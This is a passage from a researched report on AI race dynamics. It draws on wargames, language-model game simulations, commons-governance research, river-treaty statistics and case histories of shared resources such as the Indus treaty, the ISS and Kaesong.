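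Deception and theft broke many of the agreements. The Microsoft team, for example, signed a treaty not to advance AI until safety research was complete, then continued in secret. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Hasty agreements often ended in cyberattacks or military force in the last minutes of the game. A state losing the race often attacked to stop the winner from using its new AI, as the theory of preventive war predicts. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators also came to believe that a lasting agreement has to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would face the commitment problem.

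Several features of the game encourage these outcomes. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They also judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Knowing that the game will soon end may also tempt players to cheat in the final turns, whereas a real rivalry has no agreed last turn. The games are therefore better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how likely it is to fail.

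RAND has run shorter exercises about sudden AI crises. According to RAND's Girven, the organisation held 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. These came to more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later in the scenario, an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

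The players disagreed about how to respond, largely because they feared different things. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to obstruct the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures to take it. The theorists are divided by the same disagreement about payoffs. The players had the same facts, but two hours of discussion did not settle the matter. They also wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a company or a rival had really reached AGI, since so much depended on the answer.

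Everyone in Two Moonshots advised the American side, so the exercise cannot show how China would have answered an offer. Exercises with serving officials have had the same limit. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. They acted as the cabinet of a single country in a crisis over AI safety and cyberattacks, and had no rival to bargain with.

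### Language models as players

Researchers have also used language models as players. The GovSim simulation (2024) tested how models handle a shared resource that they can ruin by overuse. Among its successors, SanctSim (2025) examined one mechanism for encouraging cooperation, MoralSim (2025) used six situations, and CoopEval (2026) compared four mechanisms in four games.

*GT-HarmBench* covers far more situations, with 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly while a rival state makes the same choice. Its developers gave the scenarios to 15 models and counted how often each chose the action best for both sides together. Across all games, the models did so 61% of the time. The table gives the results for the two games that matter most in the debate over racing, along with each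 model's overall score.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 55% | 64% |
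| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |

A model that recommends racing in the prisoner's dilemma may be giving its client correct but selfish advice, so a low score there is not necessarily a mistake. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because the models chose restraint only 57% of the time on average even though mutual restraint in that game is also best for each side. Newer or larger models were not reliably more cooperative. GPT-4o did better in both games than its successor GPT-5.2, and the very small Llama 3.2 3B did better than Gemini 3 Pro.

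The developers then changed the games, for instance by letting the players communicate or make binding commitments. These changes improved outcomes by up to 31%, and adding a mediator helped most. This is encouraging for proposals to have a neutral body mediate between rivals, but the tests only covered models making a single choice in a written scenario. GPT-5.1 wrote those scenarios and also decided which ones were good enough to keep. Such results also go out of date quickly, as the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the developers could repeat the tests.

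In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out a longer crisis, the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. The models, which included DeepSeek V3.2 and others from the Chinese GLM and Kimi families, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of 30 decisions each. All eight escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the instructions also stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell back almost to its usual level, at least in English.

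The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games, and only three of the eight models did so in any game. DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, by negotiating with Denmark and leaving Greenland out. The study counts this as peaceful, but it also shows how two powerful parties can reach a deal that harms a third. Adl and Williams ran out of money before they could complete the design, and the crisis concerned territory within an alliance, so we can learn little from these rates about a race between the United States and China.

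These simulations are more useful as evidence about the advice officials might get if they consult AI in a crisis than as predictions of government behaviour. That advice could depend on which model officials use and how they describe the situation. If two rival governments each tell their models that the other is trying to coerce it, both may receive more aggressive advice than the facts justify. The simulations don't show what governments would do, because models have no voters, armies or careers to lose, and their choices reflect how companies trained them.

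## Comparative studies of shared water, fisheries and treaties

People who share a real resource have more at stake than players in a laboratory game. Farmers who misuse an irrigation canal can lose a harvest, and states that quarrel over a river can end up fighting. Researchers cannot rerun these cases with one condition changed, but they can compare many of them to look for what the successful ones have in common.

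### What long-lived commons have in common

Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that people who shared a fishery or a forest would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had long managed such resources themselves. Their rules differed from place to place, so she looked for more general features and identified eight "design principles".

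*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies. It split three of them in two and recorded, for 77 cases, which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource well. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals vary.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
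|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
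| Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities did better with each principle than without it, and one of the largest differences was for having monitors who answer to the users. A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why. In one, households paid the guards and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study.

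The 17 studies of fisheries supported the principles about as well as the studies of forests and irrigation did. Villages that manage inshore fisheries often limit fishing mainly by keeping outsiders away. At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the conflict led to four people being shot in 1999.

These comparisons do not prove that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust each other may find it easier to agree on rules and look after its fishery. The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. In one study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Some critics think the principles result from a deeper cause. Singleton and Taylor, for example, argue that Ostrom's successful communities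 consisted of people who were all vulnerable to one another.

### Which principles suit hostile states

Cox and colleagues think that shared rule-making, dispute settlement, layered organisation and proportional costs and benefits could also work on a larger scale, though they did not study large systems. Most of these have a clear counterpart between hostile states. Rivals would write the rules of an AI agreement together, since neither could impose them on the other. A standing commission could settle disputes, and inspectors could answer to both sides. National regulators could apply an international limit to domestic companies. Proportional costs and benefits are harder to agree on, because the leading state and the one behind it give up different things when they slow down.

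Graduated penalties work in a village irrigation system because a farmer who takes extra water does little lasting harm and will still be there next season. In an AI race, the first serious breach might give the violator a decisive lead before others can respond, and a mild penalty would then come too late. Boundaries are also a problem, because a limit on chips doesn't cover better algorithms or newcomers who never signed the agreement.

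The principle that a government should respect the users' rules assumes that there is a government above them. States are free of such interference, but they also have no higher court to rely on. Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements that they reached in local courts more than a century ago. (For AI companies the principle does apply, because a government can forbid them to make agreements with one another.)

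Mutual vulnerability is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. Two states that fear losing control of AI share a vulnerability, but a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage thinks it will soon be safe from its rival.

### Rivers between states

International rivers are a closer comparison, because their users are states and some of those states are enemies. *Basins at Risk* (Yoffe and Larson) describes a database of incidents over shared fresh water from 1948 to 1999, ranked by how friendly or hostile they were. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources* (Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, 2003) found that relations were overwhelmingly cooperative, and that conflicts tended to be about water quantity and infrastructure. Turgul and colleagues (2024) report that Wolf and colleagues put the cooperative share of interactions at about 67%. They also count more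 than 650 freshwater agreements since 1948 and more than 120 organisations that manage river basins.

That percentage is reassuring about water wars, but it is a share of incidents, and one armed clash can matter more than many routine meetings. It also does not show whether treaties produced the cooperation. The link between shared rivers and conflict is itself uncertain. Three earlier studies found more low-level conflict between states that share a river, but Brochmann and Gleditsch (2012) argue in *Shared Rivers and Conflict* that this link is spurious and disappears with better data and a better control for geography. States that share rivers tend to be neighbours, and neighbours have more opportunities to fight.

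Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, asked whether the design of a treaty matters. They studied pairs of states that had signed any of 315 river agreements since 1950, with one observation for each pair in each year, or about 6,600 in all. For each treaty they counted how many of four features it had:

| Feature | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as shared data on river flows | 47% |
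| A procedure for settling disputes | 35% |
| A joint commission or other international body | 35% |
| Enforcement | 7% |

They then looked at how often militarised disputes began, counting any threat, display or use of force, whether or not it concerned water. They controlled for trade, alliances, distance, relative power and several other factors. Going from abundant water to severe scarcity raised the risk of a dispute by 40%, and one state being upstream of the other raised it by 91%. Disputes were less frequent under treaties with more features, and Tir and Stinnett report that the risk was 71% lower under a treaty with all four than under a treaty with none.

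The true reduction is probably nearer 50% than 71%. The published coefficient for the model behind the 71% cannot produce a reduction of more than half, and a second version of the model gives exactly 50% where water is at its median level. Both figures are based on few real treaties, because at most 7% can have had all four features. The estimate for these treaties depends on the assumption that each added feature helps about as much as the last, so the study cannot show whether monitoring matters more than, for example, a commission.

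The four features together seemed to cut the risk by 56% under severe water scarcity and by 37% where water was plentiful. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so it gives little reason to expect such features to work especially well for rivals competing over scarce chips.

Karreth and Tir (2018), in *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, found that treaties with such features did far less for cooperation when the members' civil services were weak and too dependent on their governments, whichever feature they examined. Brochmann (2012), in *Signing River Treaties*, measured cooperation itself in all international river basins from 1948 to 1999 and found that pairs of states that signed a water treaty later cooperated more over water.

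### The selection problem

A treaty can look effective because of who signs it. Suppose that 100 pairs of states each share a river. Half are friendly, with a 2% chance of a dispute each year, and half are hostile, with a 10% chance. Most of the friendly pairs sign a treaty that has no effect, and most of the hostile pairs do not sign. The pairs with a treaty would still be expected to have fewer disputes on average than the pairs without one.

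| | Pairs that sign | Pairs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly pairs | 40 | 10 |
| Hostile pairs | 10 | 40 |
| Average yearly risk of a dispute | 3.6% | 8.4% |

A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than half. Comparing equally friendly pairs would show the mistake, but friendliness is hard to measure.

The bias can also make an effective treaty look ineffective. If 40 hostile pairs and only 10 friendly ones signed, and the treaty halved each pair's risk, the signatories' average risk would still be 4.2%, compared with 3.6% for the rest.

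States that sign river treaties differ from those that do not. *Why have some countries on international rivers been successful negotiating treaties?* (2004) reports that treaties are far more likely where the states along a river can balance one another's economic and political power. Candau and Gbandi (2023), in *When Climate Change Determines International Agreements*, estimate that one degree Celsius of warming made states 16.6% more likely to sign a water treaty.

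Tir and Stinnett avoid part of the problem by comparing signatories only with other signatories. They argue that any remaining bias works against their result, because states add more institutional features to a treaty when water is scarce and cooperation is difficult. They also modelled the choice of treaty and the outbreak of disputes together, and treaty design still had an independent effect.

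Their argument is plausible for commissions and dispute procedures, but less so for intrusive monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states accept inspections only from rivals that will not exploit them. If states along a river do the same, treaties with close monitoring would be associated with fewer disputes even if the monitoring prevented none. But river data are rarely as sensitive as missile locations, so this bias may be small.

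### Do treaties change behaviour or select for it?

The most detailed debate about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that these states were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions, after allowing for the economic conditions she could measure.

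Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Much of the change came before countries signed, with the share of future signatories that had restrictions falling from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signature. The Fund generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so it was selecting states that already largely complied.

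Von Stein also tried to correct for causes that nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated how likely each state was to sign and how likely it was to restrict payments, then checked whether the errors in the two estimates were related. If states that sign more readily than expected also restrict payments less than expected, something unmeasured is probably behind both. She found such a link among signatories and concluded that the treaty had little power of its own. She estimated its effect at about 13 percentage points, roughly half of Simmons's estimate.

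Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select its members and constrain them. A government that expects to sign may lift its restrictions early because it will soon have a reputation to protect, which is also an effect of the treaty. They also found a statistical flaw in von Stein's model and showed that most of the difference between the two estimates came from other choices, such as how they treated the time since a country's last restriction. Even on the smallest estimates, a country that had lifted its restrictions a year earlier had an 11% chance of reimposing them if it had signed and a 24% chance if it had not.

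Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a very similar state that did not sign. They looked for matches for 66 new signatories among 1,634 six-year periods in other countries' histories or in earlier years of the same countries, and found good ones for 42 to 47 of them. In the year after signing, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 24 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43. Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. They tried to capture political will through related policies, such as openness to foreign capital.

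The treaty probably had some effect, but estimates of its size from reasonable methods differed by a factor of two, even with three decades of data on a policy that outsiders could observe. Any estimate of the effect of AI agreements would be much weaker, since there are hardly any agreements to compare.

### Shallow commitments

States generally comply with the treaties they sign. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment matters little. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances, and recommend openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes.

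Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare judging agreements by how well states comply with them to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. States can likewise choose agreements that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore consider an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

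The paper's example is two states that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Larger tariff cuts benefit both states more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%. States that cannot threaten much punishment will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them, so their compliance record will look excellent.

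Several treaties fit this account. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Most cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limited those gases. In trade, commitments did become deeper, but punishment also became easier. States authorised retaliation only once under the earlier world trade agreement, whereas its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves it automatically unless every member objects.

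The best counterexamples to the theory that deep treaties need enforcement are the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing, so the cuts were less of a departure than they seemed. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because the same argument could explain almost any deep treaty that survives without enforcement.

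*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites more recent support from Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance had often failed to achieve their aims, and that adding enforcement was the main way to make them more effective. But only 7% of the river treaties included enforcement, so the good record on water may partly reflect how little many of them required.

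If AI companies promised to publish safety policies they had already written, perfect compliance would not show whether they could slow down together. A better measure of an agreement on pacing would be how much faster the companies would have moved without it. But if governments feared a loss of control enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, even a strict limit would require little that they did not already want, and mild enforcement might be enough.

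### From rivers to AI

A state's share of a river seldom gives it the power to take the rest, but a large enough lead in AI might give a state lasting power over its rivals. The river studies therefore apply better to rivals who expect to stay roughly equal than to rivals who expect one of them to win for good. Since river treaties are more common where power is balanced, an agreement on AI may also be easier to reach before either side has a large lead.

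River treaties also have more time to work than an AI agreement would. A drought can last for years, but the river and the countries that share it remain afterwards. Even the World Trade Organization's faster procedure gives its panels up to 18 months to finish a case. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the response window is only 12 months at the start and keeps shrinking. An AI commission would have to act much faster than these institutions, perhaps by suspending suspicious work first and settling the dispute afterwards.

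A downstream state can measure how much water reaches it, and shared data can help it tell whether a low flow is due to drought or to its neighbour. States have no comparable way to measure how capable a rival's unreleased AI model is. But states can also misreport things as large as warships. After the naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

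The evidence on water is more useful for the physical inputs to AI than for the race to build more powerful models. Like water, electricity from a shared grid and minerals from a common reserve are scarce, measurable and needed every year. Rivals who shared them could reasonably expect joint monitoring and a standing commission to prevent some disputes, but these measures would not stop either side from using its share to train a more powerful model.

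## Histories of jointly managed resources under political strain

Statistics on river treaties can show which designs go with fewer disputes, but it takes case histories to show what happens inside an arrangement when its members fall out. In a few well-documented cases, rivals pooled something valuable, or tried to, and politics then gave at least one of them a reason to take its share back.

### International ownership of atomic energy

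In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its scientists expected others to build them within a few years. That March, a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would take over every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Individual countries would do only the safer work, such as research with small reactors.

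The committee chose common ownership because it doubted that inspection alone would work. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to prove that a plant with a lawful purpose also had a secret one. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no monopoly and others would have time to respond before it built bombs.

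The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would share its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls. At the end of December, 10 of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

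The United States would have shared knowledge, and the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry. Neither could have taken back what it revealed, so the order of the steps mattered a great deal. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have exposed its secrets while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. This was a commitment problem, and even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build more bombs. The Soviet Union also expected the Western majority to outvote it in any common authority.

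Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies were already supplying American designs. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The plan's failure suggests that common ownership is hard to start when one side has a lead and the other expects to catch up soon. It is not evidence that common ownership breaks down under strain, because the authority never existed. When governments later agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they relied on inspections and left the plants under national control.

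### Coal and steel in western Europe

On 9 May 1950, four years after Baruch's speech, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a single authority over French and West German coal and steel, two older sources of military strength. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined France and West Germany in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

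The six countries of the European Coal and Steel Community left mines and steelworks with their owners but gave a common executive, the High Authority, power over the market. It could fine companies, tax their output and, in an emergency, limit production if the national ministers agreed. The treaty ran for 50 years and had no exit clause. It made war harder, but war remained materially possible because the mines and furnaces stood on national soil and the High Authority had no police to stop a determined government from taking back control of them.

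The first serious pressure came in 1958, when demand for coal fell as cheap oil and American coal came onto the market. By the end of the year, roughly 25 million tonnes of unsold coal lay at the Community's pits. Belgium, with its old and expensive mines, suffered most, and its miners went on strike against closures. The High Authority asked the ministers to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas and restrict imports. The ministers refused in May 1959, with France and West Germany among the opponents. West Germany had already put its own duty on imported coal. The High Authority then allowed Belgium to shield its market temporarily from the other members.

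During the crisis, the members kept the shared market but would not let the common authority decide which of them had to cut production. Yet none of them left, and in 1980, when steel was in trouble, the ministers accepted the kind of quotas they had refused for coal. The European Union grew out of the Community, which continued until its treaty expired in 2002.

Admirers of the European Coal and Steel Community credit it with ending the enmity between France and Germany, and the theory of the commitment problem offers a good argument for their view. In 1950 the Allies still limited West German steel production to about 11 million tonnes a year, and an international body controlled the distribution of coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Jean Monnet, the official who drafted Schuman's plan, expected the Americans to insist on raising the steel limit. France therefore had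 control that it would soon lose, much like the declining state in Powell's model. It exchanged this control for a smaller but lasting share, and West Germany accepted because the new rules also bound France.

But France had other protection. American, British and French troops still occupied West Germany when the Community began, and the United States had promised to defend western Europe through NATO. West Germany had no army until 1955. All six members also feared the Soviet Union and wanted American aid, so they had reasons to stay at peace with or without a common coal market. In 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty to pool their armies, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. Even these unusually friendly former enemies were more willing to share an industry that supported war than to share their forces.

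### The Indus rivers

The Indus Waters Treaty is a harder test, because India and Pakistan remained enemies. When Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947, the new border cut through one of the world's largest irrigation systems. India was upstream, and in April 1948 an Indian province shut off water to canals in Pakistan for several weeks. The World Bank (2018) recounts that it then helped the two countries negotiate for nine years and also signed the resulting treaty in 1960.

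The negotiators of the Indus Waters Treaty made cooperation easier by dividing the rivers, which left India and Pakistan with less to manage together. India received the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, on which India may build only certain kinds of project, such as hydroelectric plants with little storage. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) puts Pakistan's share at roughly 80% of the water. The two countries shared information, a commission with one member from each side, and procedures for settling disputes, but they did not operate the rivers jointly.

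Money also helped. Pakistan needed new canals and dams to replace the water from the eastern rivers, and India agreed to pay £62,060,000 towards them. According to an accompanying agreement in the United Nations treaty series, the promise of financial assistance influenced Pakistan's decision to sign. Rivals who divide a resource unequally may need an outsider to pay part of the cost, as the World Bank and several Western governments did here.

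The treaty remained in force through the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999, though India had long been unhappy with its terms. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced the next day that it was putting the treaty "in abeyance". Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reports that the suspension was to last "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". Two weeks later the countries fought for four days. India, which had kept to the treaty during earlier wars, had this time suspended it to punish Pakistan before the fighting began.

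India could suspend the treaty because Pakistan depends on rivers that reach it through Indian-controlled land and has nothing comparable to withhold in return. Pakistan turned to the law instead. In April 2026 a court of arbitration set up under the treaty held a three-day hearing on the suspension, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) notes that India did not respond to the court's invitation or appear.

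On 31 August the arbitrators ruled unanimously that India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty had no legal effect. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), they reasoned that the treaty continues until both countries agree to change or end it, and that sovereignty does not entitle a state to suspend its obligations. They also said that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, that would not be a serious breach of a treaty that deals only with water, and that such a treaty would stay in force even during an armed conflict.

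They also ordered India to stop pouring concrete for key parts of one dam, the Ratle project, until 90 days after a separate technical expert decides whether its design is lawful. Under its schedule, India would have finished most of this work before the decision, and removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be very difficult. Pakistan brought its objections to the dam in 2016, and the decision is due in July 2027.

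India rejects the ruling. It considers the court illegal because in 2022 the World Bank appointed both an expert and the court's chairman to deal with the same dispute. At the end of 2026, Pakistan and the arbitrators therefore consider the treaty fully in force, while India considers it suspended. On 18 November Pakistan took its complaint to a meeting of Security Council members (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan rejects India's move to hold Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance*, 2026).

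The exchange of information suffered first. Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) reports that Pakistan's commissioner had written to his Indian counterpart four times since the suspension about changes in the flow of the Chenab, one of the western rivers. India has also stopped sharing its construction schedule. Without such data, Pakistan cannot easily tell whether a drop in flow is due to drought or to India diverting water.

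India cannot yet keep much of the water. The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian magazine, argues that practical limits on diverting the rivers make the suspension more of a political signal than a weapon. These limits may also help explain why the treaty lasted so long, since India would have gained little water by breaking it. That protection could weaken if India builds a planned tunnel between the Chenab and the Beas, one of its own rivers. In June, Prokerala's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026) reported Pakistani protests against the plan.

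### The space station and CERN

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two scientific partnerships under the same pressure, and only one of them survived.

The International Space Station's modules belong to different partners. The Russian section has the main engines that keep the station in orbit, while the American section supplies most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that keep it pointing the right way. Any partner can withdraw with a year's notice, but it cannot simply remove its modules and continue on its own. If the partners lost control of the station, every partner's equipment and crew would be in danger, and pieces could fall on populated areas.

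The United States and Russia kept running the International Space Station together even when relations between them were bad. The United States imposed sanctions meant to weaken Russia's space industry, and the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the station from crashing if cooperation ended. His successor announced in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but it stayed. In September 2022 the two countries began carrying one of each other's crew members on their spacecraft, so that both would have someone on the station if either country's spacecraft were grounded.

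Russia and the United States agreed in July 2026 to operate the International Space Station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). In October the head of Roscosmos said they had also extended their exchange of seats on flights to the station through 2030, at the Americans' request. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* adds that Russia was discussing a further extension to 2032 with its partners. The cooperation may not outlast the station, because both countries are developing their own. But Teraz.sk's *Rusko a USA sa dohodli na prevádzkovaní vesmírnej stanice do roku 2030* (2026) reports that they plan to keep exchanging technical information.

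CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Russian institutes had contributed equipment, money and about 500 scientists to its experiments. But the accelerators are in Switzerland and France, CERN's member states control them, and Russia was never a member. The member states announced in 2022 that they intended to end the agreement, which gave the experiments more than two years to replace Russian staff and parts. However, CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

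The contrast fits the idea that mutual dependence holds partners together, but the two organisations differ in other ways. European governments, which run CERN, may have been more willing than the United States to break with Russia. The European Space Agency allows a fairer comparison because it made different decisions about two projects with Russia during the same war. It kept working with Russia on the space station, but in 2022 it ended their joint mission to put a rover on Mars. The agency had relied on Russia for the launch and the landing platform, so the break delayed the rover until at least 2028. Both projects depended on Russia, but the unfinished rover could be stored, while the space station needs both sides every day.

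### The Kaesong factories

The Kaesong industrial complex, just north of the border between the two Koreas, also depended on daily cooperation from both sides. South Korean companies began production there in 2004, after a period of better relations. The South provided the machines, management and electricity, and the North provided the land and workers. By 2015 about 120 companies employed some 54,000 North Koreans there. Either government could stop the work at once, the North by withdrawing its workers and the South by recalling its managers and turning off the power.

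At first the complex withstood severe strain. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed the North. The South then banned most trade with the North but made an exception for Kaesong. North Korea withdrew all its workers in April 2013, during a crisis over its nuclear programme. The factories reopened five months later under a new joint committee, with a promise that the political situation would never again interrupt them.

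The promise lasted less than three years. In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, South Korea closed its side of the operation, saying that the North was spending the workers' wages on weapons. The North expelled the remaining managers and seized the factories. A panel appointed by the next South Korean government found no firm evidence for the claim about wages, but the complex has never reopened. In 2020 the North blew up an office at Kaesong where officials from both sides had met.

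On the tenth anniversary of the closure of South Korea's joint industrial park with North Korea, the South's Unification Ministry expressed "deep regret" and blamed governments of both the right and the left for failing to restart the complex (Kim, 2026, *Seoul laments 'self-inflicted' closure of joint industrial park with North Korea*). That September, a Seoul court ordered the North to pay about $32.6 million for destroying the inter-Korean office (Kim, 2026, *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office*). South Korea has no obvious way to collect the money.

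### Does mutual dependence make sharing last?

A popular explanation for the space station's survival is that arrangements last when neither side can physically run the asset alone. The other cases give this explanation mixed support.

| Case | What the parties pooled | Who could take it back | Did each need the other to run it? | Main pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nothing in the end; the plan covered uranium, plants and knowledge | Nobody, in the case of knowledge | No | The American lead and the early Cold War | It never began |
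| Coal and Steel Community | Authority over a market | Each state, in practice but not in law | Partly | The coal glut of 1958–59 | Members refused emergency measures but stayed |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Information and dispute procedures; the rivers were divided | India, as the upstream state | No | Wars, then the attack of April 2025 | It survived the wars, but India has suspended it |
| International Space Station | Connected modules and crew transport | Either side, at the risk of losing the station | Yes | The war in Ukraine | It continues, with agreement to 2030 |
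| CERN and Russia | Research, equipment and staff | CERN's member states | No | The war in Ukraine | CERN ended the agreement in 2024 |
| Kaesong | Southern capital and power, northern land and labour | Either government | Yes | Nuclear and missile tests | The North closed it in 2013 and the South in 2016 |

Joint management can last without mutual dependence. The Indus treaty lasted 65 years although India never needed Pakistan's help to use its own rivers. Mutual dependence also doesn't guarantee that joint management will last. At Kaesong, neither government could run the factories alone, yet each closed the complex in turn. Both depended on it, but only slightly, since the loss barely affected South Korea's economy and North Korea could partly replace the lost wages by sending workers elsewhere.

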